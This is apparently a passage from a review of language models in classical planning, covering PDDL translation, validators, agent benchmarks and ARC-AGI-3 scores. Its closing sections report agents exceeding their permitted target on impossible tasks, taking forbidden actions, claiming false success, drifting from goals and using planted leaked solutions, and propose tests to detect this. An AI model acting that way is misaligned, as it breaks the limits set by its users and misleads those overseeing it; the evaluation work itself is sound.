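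Better prompts can also make external feedback less necessary. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) reports that its prompting method, AoT+, beat earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks without outside help. Reasoning models went much further. In both cases, though, a user still needs a validator to tell which plans are wrong.

### The model translates and a planner solves

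LLM+P leaves the search for a plan to a planner. Liu and colleagues assume that an expert has written the domain file and one example, which pairs an English description with its problem file. GPT-4 reads the example and a new description, then writes the new problem file. The planner, Fast Downward, searches for up to 200 seconds, and GPT-4 translates any plan it finds into English.

The table shows the share of the 20 tasks in each domain solved with any valid plan. The last column gives results from *LAPI(S)2* (Musumeci, Drid and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the method on the same tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

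| Domain | GPT-4 writes the plan | LLM+P with GPT-4 | LLM+P with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| Floortile | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Grippers | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Storage | 25% | 85% | 100% |
| Termes (building towers) | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Tyreworld (changing tyres) | 15% | 90% | 95% |

GPT-4 solved 24 of 140 tasks without the planner and 97 with it. When the prompt left out the example, GPT-4 solved none, even with the planner. In one such attempt, it invented a fact called `empty` and forgot to state that a block was on the table. With the example included, most failures still came from incomplete files. In Floortile, for instance, GPT-4 left tiles unconnected, so no robot could reach them.

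#### A solvable task that is the wrong task

An unsolvable file at least produces an error. A file that describes a different, solvable task does not. In the Sussman puzzle, block c starts on block a, and the goal is a on b and b on c. Suppose the model writes that c starts on the table. The planner then returns a correct plan for that file:

```
(pick-up b) (stack b c) (pick-up a) (stack a b)
```

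VAL accepts the plan because it checks the plan against the same file. With the real blocks, the third step fails because c is still on a, with b now on top of c. If the model instead left `(on b c)` out of the goal, every step of the resulting plan would work, but the tower would still be wrong.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. Its program turns two problem files into graphs of objects and facts, adds any goal facts that must be true anyway, and tests whether the graphs match, so two files with different wording can count as the same task. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote without examples, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% could be solved, but only 24.8% described the task in the prompt. About 70% would therefore have passed a planner and a validator while being wrong. Zuo and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including LLM+P, had treated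 a solvable file as a success, so the scores in the table above may be too high.

How common these errors are now depends on what the model has to write. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the model the domain file and a description that lists every fact in a fixed template. Llama 3.1 8B wrote files that parsed 76% of the time, but a planner could solve only 10% of those. After the model was trained on examples, the planner could solve 80%. Feeding the planner's error messages back to the trained model added less than one point. The plans resembled the reference plans about as often (81%), so most solvable files were probably right. When descriptions are this explicit, the typical error is a missing fact, such as a road between two places, which the planner detects.

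Writing the domain file as well is much harder. Tantakoun and colleagues wrote 24 new domains, so that models could not have memorised them, and asked models to supply the actions. They compared each model's version with the original by generating up to 100 plans per problem from each and testing whether every plan also worked in the other. Most of the models' domains ran, but the best result was 5 matches in 16 domains. In the eight hardest domains, the most common difference was that the model's version allowed plans the original did not, usually because preconditions were missing. A planner will then skip necessary steps, because that makes the plan shorter. The test is strict, though, because the best-scoring prompt gave only each action's name and parameters, and a model could reasonably fill in the rest differently. The newest model tested was GPT-5-mini.

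Musumeci and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write both files and revise them after errors. All of its plans were valid according to those files, but only 73% worked in a simulator of the real task, and only 35% did in Storage. The system had already received feedback from the same simulator, which a user with only an English description wouldn't have.

#### Agents that repair their own PDDL

The agent in *PDDLCoder* gets no such feedback. Like a coding assistant, it writes both files, runs a syntax checker and a planner, reads the output and edits the files, for up to 50 rounds. The researchers then ran each final plan in a hidden simulator. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, the agent solved 95 of 106 tasks, compared with 48 and 37 for two earlier translation systems, which failed largely because their files didn't parse. Nine of the agent's 104 plans were valid for its files but failed in the real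 task. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, 31 of 96 plans failed this way.

The agent can check its work by calling the same model again to compare the plan with the English description, without showing it the PDDL. When the researchers removed this check, the number of solved tasks fell from 95 to 73. Most of the loss was in a new domain about moving rings between pegs, where the agent often wrote rules that let a robot pull out a ring from underneath another. VAL accepts these plans because the PDDL allows the move, but comparing them with the English description can reveal the error. The check more than doubled the number of tokens the model wrote. Kambhampati and colleagues were right that GPT-4 was a poor substitute for a validator, but a stronger model can evidently catch errors that a validator can't.

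### The model writes code for the search

A model can also write code once per domain instead of working on every task. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had models write several Python functions that estimate the distance to the goal, tested them on small training tasks, and used the best one to guide a search on new tasks. The search solved many more test tasks than searches using standard general-purpose heuristics, although it ran in slow Python and the rival planners ran in optimised C++.

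Silver and colleagues (2024) removed the search too, by having GPT-4 write a Python program that produces a plan for any task in the domain. When the program failed on a training task, they gave GPT-4 the error so it could fix the program. Two training tasks were often enough for the program to work on others. This approach suits domains such as Miconic, where a simple routine exists. Where none exists, a heuristic is safer because a search can recover from bad estimates.

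### One action at a time in a simulator

Göbel and colleagues built PyPDDLEngine, which lets a model use a PDDL simulator through tools. The model can look at the current state, list the possible actions, take one, review what it has done, or submit a complete plan for validation. It can also abandon an attempt and start again, which the Act and ReAct setups in AutoPlanBench don't allow. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 102 Blocksworld tasks with three minutes for each.

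| Method | Solved (of 102) | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes whole plans, retries until one is valid | 65 | 44,705 |
| Model acts step by step in the simulator | 68 | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward | 87 | none |

The difference of three tasks could easily be chance, because each method had only one run per task. Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the simulator's feedback, which shows whether an action was possible but not whether it brought the goal closer. The model gave up on six tasks because it judged them impossible, but it solved four of them when writing whole plans.

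In AutoPlanBench, feedback led to about 70 more solved tasks out of 260 than a single attempt at a whole plan. Here the model could retry, and it usually needed two attempts on the tasks it solved and made a median of 15 on those it didn't. A validator and a few retries may therefore provide much of the benefit of step-by-step feedback with less computation, at least in Blocksworld.

On the 49 tasks that every method solved, the model's plans were mostly shorter than those of a planner configuration that keeps improving its plan until time runs out. Göbel and colleagues suspect that the model recalled solutions from its training data. The short plans are weak evidence of recall, because the ordinary method of clearing the towers and rebuilding them already gives fairly short plans. The model's methods between them solved five of the 15 tasks on which Fast Downward ran out of time, so combining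 the systems would have helped.

### What the guarantees depend on

| Arrangement | Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Model proposes, VAL checks | Every plan returned is valid | The PDDL files describe the real task |
| Model translates, planner solves | The plan is valid for the model's files | The model wrote the task that the user meant |
| Model writes a heuristic, planner searches | Every plan is valid, however bad the heuristic | The PDDL files describe the real task |
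| Model writes a program that outputs plans | None | VAL checks each plan, or someone proves the program correct |
| Model acts in a simulator | Any sequence that reaches the goal is valid | The simulator matches the real task |

None of these systems is guaranteed to find a plan within a given time. A search that covers every reachable state will eventually find one if it exists, even with a poor heuristic, but a loop that keeps prompting a model may repeat the same mistakes forever. Guaranteeing a shortest plan also requires a proof that the heuristic never overestimates the distance to the goal.

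Having a language model translate a task into PDDL is risky because VAL then checks plans against files that may contain the model's errors. When an expert has written the files, a model's errors can only waste time. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) train a small model to choose the next repair to the files, using only repair sequences that ended in a plan VAL accepted. Those repairs produced the files that VAL used, so this filter also accepts sequences that end in a valid plan for the wrong task.

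### Pairing now that models can plan

A paired system's score can be a poor measure of the model's own planning. Jiang and colleagues report 87.3% on Mystery Blocksworld for their 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a planner, against 60.5% for Claude 4.6 and 6.2% for GPT-5.2 writing plans unaided. The Llama model only had to copy facts into the right format, which doesn't require knowing what *attack* does. The comparison is also uneven, as the researchers partly acknowledge, and the 6.2% is hard to believe because GPT-5.2's predecessor, GPT-5, solved 152 of 360 much larger tasks with random names.

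Kambhampati and colleagues argued for pairing because models can't plan by themselves. That argument no longer holds for frontier models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the 360 competition tasks than any single planner. A validator is still useful, because VAL takes almost no compute to run and even Gemini wrote no valid plan for 115 of those tasks. Where PDDL files already exist, it makes sense to run a planner first and give the model the tasks the planner doesn't solve.

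For tasks described in English, the main arguments for pairing a language model with a planner or checker are now lower cost and plans that can be checked. Valmeekam and colleagues argued in 2024 that a small model with a planner or a validator would be cheaper and safer than a reasoning model. Mangannavar and colleagues' results support the claim about cost. Their trained model cut the cost of choosing repairs from $0.18 to $0.004 per task and solved at least as many tasks as the GPT-5-mini version. Saraiva and Kirste, of the University of Rostock, argue that language models should be used to make planners easier to use. They have the model build the formal task piece by piece through tools, because writing it all at once is brittle.

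It is less clear whether translation also gives more correct plans. In *PDDLCoder*, the agent solved 95 tasks, compared with 79 when the same model wrote plans directly, but 14 of the 16 extra tasks came from one domain, Satellite. The direct method solved no task with more than 100 objects, which suggests that the advantage grows with size. Musumeci and colleagues report a far larger gap. Plans written directly by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never worked in their simulator. But LLM+P also scored zero, although it starts from the correct domain file. The simulator was therefore probably rejecting plans for a reason unrelated to planning, such as unfamiliar names.

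## From planning scores to agents at work

An agent that fixes a bug or handles a customer's complaint has to put actions in the right order, but it also has to find out how the system behaves, look up missing facts, notice when a command has failed, and decide when to stop. Planning benchmarks cover only part of this. *PlanGenLLMs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language models as planners, reviews six criteria: completeness, executability, optimality, representation, generalisation and efficiency. Coverage on PDDL tasks mostly reflects the first two, which are whether the model finds a plan and whether the plan runs.

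### Five conditions that differ

Several newer benchmarks come closer to real work. In SWE-Bench Verified, an agent fixes problems that people reported in real software projects. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs such as processing data or administering a system. In AppWorld, the agent manages emails, notes and calendars in simulated apps. The table compares these tasks with the two kinds of planning test.

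| | PDDL tests | ALFWorld | Software and office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent have the rules? | Yes, every precondition and effect | No, it infers them from examples and general knowledge | Partly. It knows common tools from training but not the particular code or app |
| Can it see the whole state? | Yes | No, only the place where it stands | No, only the files and records it opens |
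| Does it get feedback? | Only if it acts step by step | After every command, but with one message for all failures | After every command, often with a detailed error message |
| Can it undo errors? | In some domains | Nearly always, at the cost of a few steps | Often for edited files, rarely for sent emails |
| Can anyone check success exactly? | Yes, with VAL | Yes, the game tracks the goal | Usually in a benchmark, often not at work |

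In a PDDL task, a model can in principle work out the whole plan before it acts. A software agent starts without knowing the code it has to change, and it has to open the files to find out which function is broken. Some of its mistakes also can't be undone. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* gives the example of a cook whose mistake uses up the ingredients, so the cook can't try again. PDDL tasks can have dead ends too, but a written plan does no harm until someone executes it.

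Real tasks often involve other people as well. Nothing changes in a classical PDDL task unless the agent acts. In τ²-Bench, the agent works in customer service and talks to a customer played by another language model, whose replies don't follow from any rules in the prompt.

### The same models on planning tasks and agent tasks

If planning scores predicted an agent's performance, models should rank similarly on planning tests and agent tests. Lu and colleagues ran four open models from 2024 on ALFWorld, on 60 games built from PDDL domains, and on two other text environments. In all four environments, the models acted step by step with ReAct-style prompts.

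| Model | PDDL games | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld (experiments) | BabyAI (moving around a grid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 76.1% | 34.4% | 49.1% |
| Mistral 24B | 13.3% | 58.2% | 15.6% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 23.1% | 8.9% | 41.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 20.9% | 2.2% | 17.0% |

The models rank in the same order everywhere, apart from a tie in BabyAI, and the correlation between the PDDL and ALFWorld scores is 0.86. This is weak evidence of a link, because there are only four models and the larger ones may simply be better at everything. The gaps between models are less consistent. Mistral 24B solved only one more PDDL game than Llama 3.1 8B, but more than twice as many household games.

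Newer models show a similar mismatch. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 solved ten times as many of the 360 competition tasks as GPT-4.1. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), which tested both with ReAct prompts, GPT-5 scored 49.3% on ALFWorld and 59.3% on τ²-Bench, compared with 44.1% and 48.7% for GPT-4.1. The two studies ran the models differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a large lead in writing long plans can shrink to a modest one when each step brings new information and the required plans are short.

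The main experiment in that paper gives more direct evidence that one part of planning, predicting the effects of actions, matters to agents. The researchers trained small models to predict what the environment would return after each action, with no reward for finishing tasks. This task resembles PlanBench's plan execution test, where GPT-4 did badly. The training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%, and another small model's score on τ²-Bench from 31.9% to 38.8%. The training data came from the same environments, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with them.

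Further training with a reward for success raised the 7-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld score to 87.9%, far above GPT-5's, but its τ²-Bench score reached only 43.7%, below GPT-4.1's. The model is not a better agent than GPT-5 in general, so an ALFWorld score from a model that practised on the games can't be compared with one from a model that did not.

### The arithmetic of long plans

Suppose a model writes a whole plan without feedback, and each step is right with probability p, whatever happened before. A plan of n steps is then valid with probability

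```
P(valid plan) = p^n
```

The table gives the per-step accuracy a model needs for a 50% or a 90% chance of a valid plan. The last row uses the length of GPT-5's longest valid plan.

| Steps | Needed for a 50% chance | Needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.59% | 99.47% |
| 70 | 99.01% | 99.85% |
| 200 | 99.65% | 99.95% |
| 1,729 | 99.96% | 99.994% |

To have an even chance of completing a 1,729-step plan without an error, a model must average only about one error per 2,500 steps. The formula is useful for showing how demanding long plans are, but its assumption that errors are independent is wrong.

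Real errors cluster. A model that has misread a rule will break it whenever it comes up, while on a task it has understood it may make no errors at all. Take a model that gets 1% of its steps wrong on average, and a set of 200-step tasks:

```
errors spread evenly over all tasks:       0.99^200             ≈ 13% solved
2% errors on half the tasks, none on rest: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98^200 ≈ 51% solved
```

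At the same average error rate, clustered errors make a blind plan more likely to succeed than the formula implies. They are also harder to repair, because an agent that has misunderstood something will probably make the same mistake on its next attempt.

#### What feedback changes

An agent that acts step by step can survive an error if it notices the error and can undo it. Call the chance of both together r, and assume that the agent then tries the step again with the same odds as before. The chance q that the step ends up right is

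```
q = p + (1 − p) × r × q,    so    q = p / (1 − (1 − p) × r)
```

For a 200-step task and a model that gets 98% of its steps right at the first attempt, this gives:

| Share of errors noticed and undone (r) | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 99% | 96% |

The model averages about four errors per task and finishes only if it repairs all of them. The silent failures that Chen and Chen introduced into ALFWorld show how much r matters. Once their script had a rule for repeating failed actions, it solved every game again, because each retry was independent and had the same chance of success. When an agent keeps repeating an invalid command, as the agents studied by Dupty and colleagues often did, r is close to zero however good the feedback is.

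Whether an agent can notice an error also depends on what information it still has. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes tests in which researchers edited an agent's notes partway through research tasks that it would otherwise have completed. When they changed the plan just after the agent had written it, the agent had nothing to check it against and followed the altered plan to the end. When they changed a fact several steps after the agent had established it, the agent often caught the mistake, because the search results behind the fact were still in the conversation. After the agent had cleared its conversation and kept only the notes, it again had nothing to check them against, and it never recovered. The tests were qualitative, with no rates.

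Errors can also pass from one agent to another. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that recent models which otherwise kept to their goal often drifted from it when their history contained steps by a weaker agent that had already drifted. Multiplying separate probabilities for each step can't represent this, because one bad step lowers the odds of success for all later ones.

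### Feedback that agents do not use

Experiments on interactive tasks show that agents systematically overlook some kinds of information, whereas the calculation above treats noticing an error as a matter of chance.

#### Unexpected discoveries

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, they put a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, they added a command whose documentation stated that it returned the full solution. They counted how often the agent came across the solution and how often it opened or used it. The results cover gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning.

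| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack "environmental curiosity" and use the environment mainly to fetch information they expect. An agent might also leave such a file alone on purpose, because using a leaked answer looks like cheating. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and the second would be a good sign.

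Other results support their reading. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used a solution it had seen in 46% of runs when it had more room to reason, up from 18%. Adding a file-editing tool on SWE-Bench made agents less likely to look at the solution, which suggests they went straight to editing. A prompt telling the agent to investigate every file it found gave the best results on both the planted tasks and the original Terminal-Bench. All three models are behind the frontier, so the rates for the strongest agents may differ.

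Training for a benchmark can make this worse. Engländer and colleagues compared a model trained on AppWorld's own tasks with one trained on a wider range of terminal tasks. On AppWorld with planted solutions, the model trained on AppWorld solved more tasks at the first attempt (44% against 35%) but fewer within ten attempts (66% against 69%), and its attempts were more alike. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which let agents explore environments for up to 100 steps without a task, also found that training for task completion can narrow exploration.

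#### Actions without a task

An agent should also notice when it has no usable instructions. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) tested this by replacing the task description with "xxxx" at moments from the middle of recorded episodes. The history, current observation and available actions stayed the same, and the prompt explicitly allowed the agent to ask a question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

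The agent was much more likely to act when the next step seemed obvious. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time when, say, it was holding an object and had reached a place to put it, but only 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or a destination. The earlier actions give some clue to the goal, so guessing was sometimes reasonable. But an agent holding a book beside a shelf can't know whether the user wanted it on the shelf or the desk.

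Liu and colleagues also gave models a new, complete task that made the recorded next action wrong. The models chose that wrong action more often as they were trained on successful episodes. In one case, a trained model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. This is good evidence that imitation training on a benchmark can teach models to repeat a familiar sequence of actions instead of following the instructions. A success rate on familiar tasks would not reveal this, because the familiar sequence is also the right one for those tasks.

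#### Knowing when to stop

Lu and colleagues measured how many steps an agent wasted after it last made progress towards the goal. Llama 3.1 8B wasted an average of 13.8 steps per ALFWorld game, out of a limit of 40. Successful games count as zero, so it wasted an average of about 18 steps in the games it failed.

They then had the same model check after every step whether it should stop. For Llama 3.1 70B, this cut the average ALFWorld game from 19.0 steps to 13.4 but also lowered the success rate from 76.1% to 70.2%. For the 8B model, the check lowered success on the PDDL games from 11.7% to 1.7% and on BabyAI from 41.1% to 16.1%, because the model stopped far too early. In these experiments, the models that failed most often were also the worst at recognising failure. All of these models are old, and the best current ones may judge their own progress much better.

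### ARC-AGI-3, where the agent has to discover the rules

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, removes the information that PDDL tests supply. The agent plays games it has never seen. At each step it receives a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of legal actions, with no description of the objects, rules or goal. The score compares how many actions the agent needs on each level with how many people needed. Humans can solve all the games, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%.

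By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on the games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The models released since then score far higher:

| Model | Standard set-up | Best published score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and most of the best scores come from ARC Prize's table of results. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up, while GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall.

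The main difference between the set-ups is what the model can remember. In the standard one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long conversations. Across levels of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter and between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard set-up. Memory therefore mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The 8-puzzle results also suggested this, since GPT-5 solved no puzzles when it chose moves without a record of earlier positions.

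OpenAI had already described the effect for GPT-5.6 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised that model's score even more with a different approach in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They had it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This is like writing a PDDL domain file by experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way on the public games, compared with 13.33% in the official set-up. Part of the gain comes from rerunning the games that went badly and keeping the better score.

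Later models do much of this unprompted. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra invented its own compact notation for a game's objects and rules, and with the adapter it used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that frontier models can work out unfamiliar rules and then plan efficiently with them. ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so an action that worked once will work again in the same situation.

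Gains on ARC-AGI-3 do not carry over to other agent tasks at the same rate. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the standard ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. On OSWorld 2.0, where an agent operates a computer, the score rose only from 65.7% to 72.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, though the average time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently use a computer well despite its low ARC-AGI-3 score, so that score was a poor guide to its usefulness as an agent.

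### What planning scores can tell a safety evaluator

Safety evaluators want to know what an agent could do if it tried and how reliably it will do what its user intends, and a planning score is an imperfect guide to both.

A low score can greatly understate what an agent could do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% or 95% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, depending on the software around it. PDDL tests that don't let the model run code understate an agent's ability in the same way. A model with a poor unaided score may still be able to carry out a long plan as an agent, especially if the plan allows retries. An evaluator who wants an upper estimate of ability should test the agent with tools, memory and several attempts.

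A model that solves 98% of tasks still fails one in fifty. When an agent is doing real work, the harm from a failure depends on whether the agent notices it and can undo it, which a coverage score doesn't measure. Two agents with the same coverage could differ greatly in r, and the arithmetic above suggests that on long tasks that difference would matter more than a small difference in accuracy per step. Evaluators could measure r by making some actions fail and counting how often the agent repairs the damage.

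#### Agents that are blocked

An agent sometimes can't reach its goal by permitted means. A safe agent reports this and stops. o1-preview wrote full plans for more than half of the unsolvable Blocksworld tasks, so in 2024 it would have been a poor choice for work where this can happen.

OpenAI has tested more recent models on a related problem, whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards of the released product, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

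These results may be linked to the unsolvable planning tasks, but this is only a plausible inference. An agent that wrongly believes a goal is reachable has a reason to keep trying, and each new attempt is a chance to do something it shouldn't. But an agent can also recognise that the permitted route is closed and take a forbidden one, which is a failure to respect limits rather than a planning error. Models can also make the opposite planning error, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up on Blocksworld tasks that it could solve.

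Planning tasks would help separate these cases, because a classical planner can often prove that a small task has no solution. Researchers could give an agent such a task, tell it plainly that it may report that no plan exists, and make available a forbidden action that would achieve the goal. If the agent claimed success without reaching the goal, that would be a planning or reporting error. If it took the forbidden action, researchers might be able to tell from its recorded reasoning whether it knew that no permitted plan existed.
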